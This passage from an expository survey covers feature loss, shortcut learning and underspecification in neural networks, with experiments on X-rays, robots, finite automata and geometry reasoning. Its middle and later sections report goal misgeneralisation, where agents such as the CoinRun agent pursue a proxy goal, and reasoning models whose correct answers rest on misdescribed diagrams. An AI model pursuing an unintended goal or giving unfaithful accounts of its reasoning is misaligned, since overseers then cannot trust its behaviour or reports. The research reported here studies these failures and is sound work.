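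*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single number in which to store them. If it stores only one feature and always reads the other as absent, its expected error is $p$. It can instead store the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing the number therefore gives a lower expected error when $p$ is below one-half.

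We can add importance to the example by giving the second feature a weight $c$ in the loss, against 1 for the first. Dropping it now costs $cp$ and sharing costs $(1 + c)p^2$, so sharing is better only if

$$p < \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

A feature with a tenth of the weight is worth storing only if both features occur less than about 9 per cent of the time. A feature with no weight is never worth storing, because it can't lower the loss and sometimes distorts the reading of the other feature. If a size-sorting machine were this short of space, it would do best to discard information about bruises, however rare they were.

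Rarity has two effects here that are easy to confuse. When all features are rare they seldom collide, so the network can store more of them. But a feature that is rarer than its competitors contributes less to the loss, and is more likely to go. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found both effects in larger versions of the model. With 10,000 equally important and equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest even though nothing distinguished them. Wide networks stored them all. The width needed to store everything grew roughly as

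$$\bar{E} \log \frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar{E}$ the average number active at once. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to survive.

How sharply a feature drops out also depends on the network's design. In the original toy model, a small change in a feature's importance or rarity can switch it from stored to dropped. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studies toy networks made of several specialised parts, called experts, and reports that these sudden switches disappeared as the number of experts grew. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their model to real networks.

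### When an output goes silent

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied what happens to a feature that a network already encodes once the loss stops rewarding it. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them. In the main experiment, they took two features, A and B, that pointed in opposite directions along the same line, and penalised the output for B until it was almost always zero.

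They scored detection by how often an input with B gets a higher output than an input without B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At first they froze the encoder, the part of the network that computes the four numbers. After the penalty, the B output scored 0.505 on average over 100 networks, which is almost chance. They then took the constant that the network adds to the B output before applying the ReLU and reset it to its value from before the penalty. Changing this one parameter raised the score to 0.815. The network was still computing a useful signal for B, but training had pushed it below zero, where the ReLU erased the differences. The recovery was only partial, since the restored output caught 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B, with about 1 per cent false alarms.

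Samanta and colleagues point out that freezing the encoder guarantees that the information survives. When they let the encoder change at the same rate as the rest of the network, the strength of B's encoding fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and resetting the constant no longer helped.

They also ran a version in which the loss covered only the other 15 outputs. B was now in the same position as bruises on an apple that a machine sorts by size, present in the input and irrelevant to everything the loss counted. Its encoding still shrank, to 0.0025. The reason is interference. B shared four numbers with 15 other features and was independent of them, so whenever it appeared it disturbed their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, which include holding the rest of the network fixed, the loss on the other outputs is

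$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v$$

Here $v$ is the encoding of B, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs in the full network, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the representation. Training lowers this loss by shrinking $v$, except along directions that affect no other output.

Some information about B remained even after the penalty. A linear probe scored 0.508, close to chance, but a more flexible probe scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before the penalty. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.506, so the remaining trace was too faint for a noisy system to rely on. These are tiny networks with artificial data, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

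### Recovering what a network neglects

Last-layer retraining gives similar evidence from full-sized image classifiers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced the method in 2022, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one test, they trained a network on photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually matched the bird. The network relied on the background and often misclassified birds when the two didn't match. They then kept all its internal features fixed and retrained only the output layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of birds rose from about 75% to more than 90%.

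The network had therefore encoded the birds well enough, but its output layer had given them too little weight. However, Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, so some of its bird features may have come from that earlier training.

The results are less encouraging for CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make CLIP represent it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but that DINOv2 represents quite differently. They called these CLIP-blind pairs, and for 150 of them they wrote two questions each about the visible differences. People answered both questions correctly for about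 96 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4V, then one of the strongest models that accept images, did so for about 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

A similarity of 0.95 still allows a difference that a later component could read, as the collapsed clusters in CIFAR-10 did. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V, so its mistakes may not come from a CLIP-like component. The scores are from early 2024, several generations of models ago. The pairs are better evidence about what training on an image-caption objective tends to leave out than about what current systems can see.

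### What favours loss and what favours retention

Spare capacity protects a feature because, in the formula for B, training does not change an encoding that lies along directions no other output uses. A wide network is more likely to have such directions than one that compresses 16 features into four numbers. The protection may be weaker in practice because many training procedures include weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters that the loss does not maintain. Samanta and colleagues left weight decay out of their experiments.

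Narrow training data can make a feature harder to decode without shrinking its encoding. Samanta and colleagues repeated the training on the 15 other outputs with B missing from every input. This time the encoding of B did not shrink, because a feature that never appears causes no errors. But the score of a linear probe for B still fell from 0.867 to 0.702, probably because the encodings of the other features had moved. If the same holds for a classifier fine-tuned only on X-rays, its ability to recognise other kinds of image deteriorates because nothing in the data maintains it while the rest of the network changes, not because fine-tuning actively removes it.

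Information loss also builds up with depth. A layer that receives only the output of the layer before it can't hold more information about the image than that layer did. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues froze the first layer but let a middle layer change. Resetting the constant then raised detection of B only to 0.538, and restoring the output weights as well brought it to 0.688, still short of the original 0.787. Since the first layer was frozen, the damage had happened after it. Failing to find a neglected feature in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the network never registered it, so it is worth probing the early layers too.

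Longer training tends to remove features the target does not require, but slowly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the representations first grouped by the ten original classes and only later by the five labels. The finer grouping was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, but a difference may remain detectable long after it has become too small to be of much use. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which networks that collapsed further on their training data did worse when researchers reused them for other tasks.

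Pretraining on broad data appears to do the most to preserve features the target does not require. Besides the fine-tuned ResNets, Yang, Kar and colleagues trained some from scratch on the narrow datasets. With Mahalanobis distance as the detector, these had a false positive rate of 34.7 per cent on other domains, against 16.2 per cent for the pretrained ones. The two groups also differed in loss function and length of training, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. But a pretrained network may retain features that an earlier target required, even if its current target does not.

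## Which feature is learned when several would do

When two features predict the label equally well, a network can reach the best score with either one. The target therefore doesn't determine which feature the network learns, or how it behaves on inputs where the two features predict different labels.

Suppose a machine has to separate apples from pears, and in its training pictures every apple is red and every pear is green. It could use colour or shape to label every training picture correctly, so the two rules have equal loss. New pictures from the same orchard won't show which rule it learned either. The machine then moves to a packing plant where half of the apples and half of the pears are red. The shape rule still labels every fruit correctly, but the colour rule is right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

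Now suppose that one training picture in every hundred had broken the pattern by showing a green apple or a red pear. Shape then has the lower loss, but not by much. The best a colour rule can do is to give a probability of 99 per cent to the fruit that the colour suggests, for an average log loss of

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

A machine that gives every picture even odds has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and the shape rule can bring the loss down to 0. Going by colour alone therefore achieves about 92 per cent of the possible reduction.

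The push towards shape also weakens once the network has learned colour, because learning either feature first removes most of the errors that would have led the network to learn the other. In the toy model by Masip and colleagues, the encoding of a feature changes in proportion to the average product of the network's error and the feature. If an apple's shape counts as 1 and a pear's as −1, this average has a size of 0.5 at the start, when the network gives every picture even odds. After the network has learned the best colour rule, the average is 0.02 if the data include the exceptions and zero if they don't.

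### Shortcuts, underspecification and simplicity bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. Researchers also use the word for the feature such a rule relies on, such as the colour of the fruit. In the paper's demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. It could also have told the training pictures apart by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

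Underspecification means that the data and the target don't determine which of several rules a network will learn, even though the rules behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by retraining models and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. The retrained models could perform alike on the usual test but differently under other conditions, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) recount in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

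Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to settle on features that are simpler to compute. It is distinct from underspecification, which is a property of the task. The fruit task without exceptions is underspecified, and a simplicity bias may explain why a network learns colour. Colour is a shortcut only because the packing plant mixes the colours, and it would have been a good feature if apples had stayed red. Adding the exceptions removes the underspecification, but a network may still rely on colour if training stops early.

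Which features count as simple depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues used a network that connected every pixel to every unit. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have used position in this way.

The feature a network has learned is also easy to misdescribe. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller version of the maze. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others that differed only in random seed still chose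 the gem.

The proposed explanation is that images reach the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line through the green channel would also respond to a green line, which would look like a preference for shape. This accounts for only part of the behaviour. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. A rare exception was the one agent, out of 512 trained to reach a white line, that navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

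### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers trained a network on these two collections combined and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance).

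On new images from the same two hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.931. On images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images, it was 0.815. The Indiana figure has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861 on the pooled images.

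Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. This shows that the images contained the information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. But the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of its combined AUC of 0.931 came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

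Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the shortcut.

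Unlike the fruit task, this task was not underspecified, because a network that ignored the hospital would have scored worse on the pooled data. Signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are imperfect evidence, so knowing which hospital the X-ray came from improved the prediction, just as bruises helped the apple-sorting machine when its camera was blurred. The best score therefore required the network to use a feature that the doctors would not have wanted it to use.

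### Running past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can look like a different goal. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game where an agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal.

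Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

A few exceptions are not always enough, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that broke the usual pattern in three grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. With standard training, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were exceptions. In the third, the threshold was about 1 per cent.

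They also prove why a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals may fail to rule out the wrong one. Total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of levels in which going to the corner is not the best way to get the cheese. An agent that always heads for the corner as efficiently as possible loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, though the proof does not show that it will.

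The agent in CoinRun may still be able to see the coin. In tests by Langosco and colleagues, even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could hit only by accident. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) describes an agent, trained on an earlier version of the game, with internal features that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin, the agent's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent. That agent encoded coins and used them to estimate its chance of success, but this does not show that they affected its moves.

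The same article proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun generates a new arrangement of objects for every game level, and the interpretable features were features of objects. To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different game levels, and two of the researchers judged which features were interpretable. On average, they judged 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. The share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent.

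The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. *Understanding RL Vision* calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". Adding lower-level variety, such as randomly generated artwork, did not help the researchers visualise the features, so they suggested that variety may matter only in relation to what the task requires. The 2025 grid-world experiments tested which goal an agent pursues, which is a separate question from whether its features are interpretable. Training on thousands of varied layouts can produce a clear coin detector even if the coin is always at the end of the level, which leaves open whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

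A reward function can also learn shortcuts when it is a trained network. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the rewards in Atari games from the screen. In Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the displayed score, and its predictions became much noisier when they removed the score. In Breakout, the network relied on the ball. Breakout also displays a score, but the score updates one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

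### Robots that ignore their instructions

The same problem affects current robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. If each scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, the image already predicts the instruction.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* using LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They swapped each task's instruction for that of another task possible in the same scene. In one group of tasks, a single scene supports ten goals, so the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. A model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97 per cent of these trials. In another group, where each task has its own arrangement of objects,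 the model followed the new instruction in 0 to 1 per cent of trials and did the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent. A single model trained on both groups behaved the same way.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the pattern with an inequality. Let $v$ be what the camera shows, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. With ten equally likely tasks per scene, it is about 3.3 bits. With only one task per scene, it is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the demonstrated action beyond what is in the image.

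Researchers also trained models without instructions, to test how far images alone would go. On 24 tabletop tasks, such a model succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for a model with instructions. On the LIBERO tasks where one scene supports many goals, the success rates were 9.8 per cent without instructions and 97.4 per cent with them. These comparisons show when a robot can do without instructions. The swapping experiment is better evidence that a robot trained with instructions ignores them.

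The inequality shows only that a model can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without depending on the instruction. Lian and colleagues are wrong to argue that it also prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. Xie and Alanwar ran their swapping test on a second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, in the scenes with their own arrangements. The model followed the new instruction in 28 per cent of trials, did the usual task in 30 per cent and completed neither in 42 per cent. Its training had preserved a response to the instruction even though the target did not require one.

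They also tried to create a shortcut. In every training image from the scene with ten goals, they painted a coloured square that identified the task, so the robot no longer needed the instruction. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot followed the instruction in 92 per cent of trials, about as often as a robot trained without squares (93 per cent). They think this happened because the network could already use language before this training began, so it fitted the demonstrations by following the instructions and had little left to learn from the square. The result held for one model and a fairly short period of training, but it is consistent with the fruit machine calculation, in which learning one feature removes the errors needed to learn the other.

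### Neglected but not invisible

A robot that ignores an instruction may still encode it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in models whose behaviour mostly did not depend on the instruction. These models did use it when the scene left the goal unclear. By contrast, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that made almost the same movement when its instruction was a string of random letters, and that reached for a bottle of salad dressing the researchers had removed from the scene.

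Failures like these can have different causes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models by moving the requested object or requesting a different one. When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the place that suited the scene's original task. The three $\pi$-family models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so they did use the instruction, but as a cue to a memorised place.

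In $\pi_{0.5}$, the network's attention (the weights that control how it combines parts of its input) linked the object's name to its new position. To test whether this affected the robot's actions, Zhang and colleagues separately blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. With neither blocked, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It never reached the object when they stopped the image part of the network from reading the instruction, but it succeeded in 64 trials when they stopped the action part from reading the instruction directly. So the network encoded and used the object's new position, but the memorised place usually had more influence on the action. In the original scenes, the robot still succeeded in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, because both routes directed it to the same place.

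Robots do respond to some aspects of language. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the models $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but much less to rephrasing or to mentions of objects that were not there. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for driving models, some of which barely changed course when given opposite instructions. It adds that only controlled training comparisons can show how much of this comes from reliance on the scene.

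### Choosing what to vary

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. Moving the coin did this in CoinRun, and equalising pneumonia rates did it for the X-rays. SimLingo, a driving model, trains on several instructions for the same scene, each with its own action. If the network already encodes the intended feature, retraining only its last layer on balanced examples takes less compute.

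Other methods do not change the data. Lian and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. Success on an unfamiliar set of simulated tasks rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. Without further training, Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route while the robot was running. In tests with moved objects, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

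Each of these remedies depends on someone knowing which feature the system neglects or wrongly relies on. The Seaquest score is easy to remove once someone has noticed it. Collecting more data does not remove this need, because even very large datasets contain systematic correlations, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. A reasonable guess can also be wrong. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that the team's models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The team had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading correlations, but models trained on them also did well on their own data and poorly elsewhere.

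Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that does not require anyone to identify the shortcut. A second algorithm picks the training levels with the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level $\theta$ and what the agent's policy $\pi$ earns there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the algorithm keeps selecting those levels for training. In the cheese maze, every version of the method produced agents that pursued the cheese even when it was outside the corner in only 1 per cent of the underlying levels. Standard training failed at that share. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the maximum possible reward were inaccurate.

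The method also needs levels that break the pattern, and a reward that is correct in those levels. When none of the original levels broke the pattern, the method worked only if the algorithm could create such levels by editing others. If a designer builds a simulator that can only place cheese in the corner, the algorithm cannot create them.

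## Whether reward teaches a system the state of its task

A trained system may never learn a feature that its target requires, because training may end far short of the best score. To study this, Allchin built small tasks in which he knew exactly what an agent had to track, then looked for that information inside the trained network.

### Steering a machine with a hidden state

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with fixed sets of states and symbols and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Some states count as accepting. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is "even" or "odd" according to how many 1s have appeared so far, so a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

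One symbol appears at each step. The agent picks it half the time, and otherwise the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is its turn to pick, and how many steps remain, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is accepting (even, in parity) and 0 if not. The input always contains enough information for the agent to work out the state by counting.

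Because Allchin knows the table, he can calculate the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the end. Let $V(q, r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $\delta(q, a)$ the state that follows symbol $a$, and $c$ the share of steps that the agent controls:

$$V(q, r) = c \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\, \mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

In parity, an agent that knows the state with one step left wins for certain if the step is its own and half the time if it is not. Its win rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. Earlier steps can't raise this figure, so 0.75 is the best rate for episodes of any length. All of Allchin's rewards are given as fractions of this best rate, so perfect play scores 1 and random play, which wins half the time, scores 0.67.

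The main agent is a recurrent network, which reads the symbols one at a time and updates a memory after each. A linear probe predicts the automaton's state from the network, and its score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. To test capacity, Allchin also trained the same kind of network with the true state as the label. It learned to give the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so if the same network fails to learn the state from reward, its design is not the cause. Other designs failed this test, including a plain transformer that was right only 54 per cent of the time on long parity sequences, about chance.

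### When the state fails to appear

Allchin compared two training methods, A2C and PPO. A2C is REINFORCE with an estimate of the expected reward subtracted from the actual reward to make the updates less noisy. PPO, the stronger method, uses each batch of experience several times and limits the size of each update. In the second task below, the symbols form a binary number that the agent has to make divisible by 3. The figures are averages over five runs in which every step received credit for the final reward.

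| | Parity: reward | Parity: probe score | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| Trained on the true state | – | about +0.46 | – | about +0.60 |

A2C, the weak method, did no better than random play, and the probe found no sign of the task's state. PPO recovered part of the state in both tasks. With five times as much training, A2C reached 0.95 on divisibility by 3 and its probe score was +0.34, so its earlier failure on that task was due to too little training. The extra training made no difference on parity.

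Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Different states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, so a single miscounted symbol makes every later count wrong. By contrast, in a two-state machine that records only whether the last symbol was 0, the state depends only on the latest symbol, so that is all an agent needs to remember.

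To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained agents on them with PPO. He counted a failure when the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. A more flexible probe changed few of these results. Allchin had also expected that a measure of the agent's influence over the outcome would separate hard permutation automata from easy ones, but it did not do so on the new automata.

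The probe might have tested for distinctions the task did not require, since some states may be interchangeable when only winning matters. Allchin therefore merged states that had the same optimal value and the same optimal actions at every remaining length, much as a state abstraction would, and scored the agents again, but none of the verdicts changed.

Agents rarely earned high reward without learning the task's state. Among the 106 automata on which the probe failed, the median reward was 0.48 of the best achievable, and only two reached 0.85. Those two do not contradict the weak form of the claim, which concerns only the best achievable score. On the other 104, the agents lacked a feature that would have helped them, so the training process limited them rather than the target. The tasks are tiny and the study has a single author, but the tests of capacity strongly support this reading.

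### Perception gaps and planning gaps

These 106 cases are perception gaps, because the same kind of network could represent the state when trained on it directly. Allchin classes a case as a planning gap when the probe recovers the state but the reward stays below 0.85. Agents had planning gaps on 21 of the new automata and solved the remaining 26.

We cannot tell from reward alone whether an agent has failed to learn the state of its task or failed to act on it. On an automaton that Allchin extracted from code that checks the last digit of product barcodes, the agent earned far less than the best reward and had a probe score of +0.03. On another task, in which the sequence had to end in 1000, the agent earned only 0.41 of the best reward but had a probe score of +0.62. The first agent needs help learning the state, while the second needs help acting on it.

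A planning gap may mean that the agent ignores the state or that it uses the state badly. Allchin tested this on a similar task by editing the network's internal numbers along the direction the probe read. In two of five runs, the edit changed the agent's action no more often than a random edit of the same size, so the test gave no evidence that those agents used the state. In the other three, the edit had more effect than a random one, and in one of these it produced the predicted action 47 per cent of the time.

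### One reward at the end

A single reward at the end of an episode provides little information about what happened early on. Suppose the agent picks a 1 early in a parity episode. Once the environment adds one random symbol, even and odd are equally likely whatever the agent picked. The average reward therefore does not depend on the early choice, even though the final state does.

Allchin derives a limit on the learning signal that reaches such a choice in a permutation automaton. Let $s$ be the number of steps that follow it, and $\sigma$ the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states in their chances of success. The signal is at most proportional to

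$$\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s$$

For parity, $\sigma$ is 0 and $c$ is one-half, so ten steps before the end the limit is less than a thousandth of its value at the last step. The derivation assumes that the symbols in between do not affect the agent's later choices. This is roughly true of an untrained agent but not of one that has learned to count, so Allchin offers the derivation as a possible explanation for the failures, not as a proof that reward cannot teach parity.

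The last choice affects the reward only in combination with the parity. An agent with no information about the parity in its memory wins equally often with a 0 and a 1, so the reward doesn't favour either choice. Updates could strengthen a weak encoding of the parity if the network already had one, but otherwise there is little for them to strengthen.

The difficulty is less severe when an early success is permanent. If the right sequence of requests takes a workflow into an accepting state that it never leaves, later random requests can't undo that success. Allchin extracted seven automata from records of real processes, including loan applications and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all of them. The automata were simplified versions of the workflows, but the results suggest that the failure on parity and barcodes may not be typical of office work.

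### Adding something to predict

Two additions helped on a harder task, in which the binary number had to be divisible by 5. The first was an extra symbol at every step that identified the current state 10 per cent of the time and was random otherwise. The second was an auxiliary loss (an extra term in the training target) for predicting that symbol before it appeared.

When the extra symbol was always random, the agent reached 0.50 of the best reward and a probe score of +0.14, so predicting noise taught it nothing useful. With the informative symbol but no prediction loss, it reached 0.90 and +0.38. Adding the loss raised these to 0.93 and +0.47. The loss helped more on episodes longer than any in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The size of the improvement over 0.50 is uncertain, because that figure comes from three runs and five runs of the unmodified task averaged 0.72.

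Most of the gain came from the observations, which now occasionally showed the agent the state directly, though it had always been computable from the symbols. A prediction loss can only help an agent learn what the predictions depend on. When Allchin trained agents to predict the ordinary symbols in parity, which are mostly random draws, the prediction loss added nothing.

Pretrained networks can represent part of the state before they are trained on the task. Allchin presented the same kind of task as text to Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. Before any training on divisibility by 5, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model identified the state 61 per cent of the time 8 steps into the task, where chance was 20 per cent. By 24 steps, the probe's accuracy was close to chance. In reinforcement learning on a short version of divisibility by 7, five of six runs came close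 to the best possible reward, but all five then fell back. In two runs whose performance had collapsed below random play, Allchin could still read the state from the network well above chance. He found no case in which a network earned high reward without representing the state, perhaps because part of the state was represented from the start.

### Right answers from misread images

Models that reason about images also begin with a pretrained network, and much of their reinforcement learning rewards little except the final answer. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward $r_i$ that depends mainly on whether its answer is correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

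$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number replaces the return in REINFORCE, and it is the same for every word of a solution. Sentences that describe the picture and sentences that reason about it therefore receive the same training signal, so a misreading of the picture is reinforced whenever the answer is right.

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2025) gives an example from a model trained this way. The model was shown a diagram of a circle and a tangent and asked to choose the radius from four options. It attached the given lengths to the wrong lines and calculated about 13.75, which was not among the options. After a faulty check, it chose 9.45, the correct answer. In training, this solution would receive the same reward for its answer as a flawless one.

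To see how common this is, three annotators read solutions to 50 geometry problems and marked any false description of the diagram that mattered to the answer. Before training with a reward for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved 30 problems but misread the diagram in 11 of them. After training, it solved 38 and misread the diagram in 15. The older Qwen2-VL solved 19 before training, with 4 misread diagrams, and 28 after, with 5. Training did not clearly change the share of correct answers that relied on a misread diagram, which was more than a third for the newer model both before and after.

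These counts cover what the models wrote, which may differ from what their networks encoded. A false sentence about a diagram therefore does not prove that the network failed to encode the diagram correctly, and a self-report cannot establish that a feature is absent.

### Does rewarding answers improve perception?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that reward does not effectively teach a model the state of its task. Qwen2.5-VL described 22 of the 50 diagrams correctly before training and 24 after, and Qwen2-VL went from 19 to 23. The researchers compared each model before and after training with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the result changed and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if gains and losses were equally likely. Qwen2.5-VL improved on four problems and got worse on two (p = 0.69). Qwen2-VL improved on five and got worse on one (p = 0.22). Both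 p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

With six changes, though, the test could reach significance only if all six were in the same direction (p = 0.03). Five improvements and one decline would give a p-value of 0.22. The observed gains of 4 and 8 percentage points may be due to chance, but the test can't exclude a real improvement of that size.

In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They took geometry problems whose facts were already written in a formal language and drew new diagrams from those facts. They also turned each fact into a two-choice question, such as which of two named angles measures 50 degrees. The questions cover every fact the formal solution needs. A text version of each problem states the same facts in words, so that a model can be tested on reasoning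 alone.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 50, from an existing test | 926, with newly drawn diagrams |
| Models | Two, trained for the study on one geometry dataset | Released models from seven families of similar size, trained on different data |
| Measure of perception | Misreadings in a written solution | About seven two-choice questions per problem |
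| Effect of reinforcement learning | No significant gain | Gains in all seven families |

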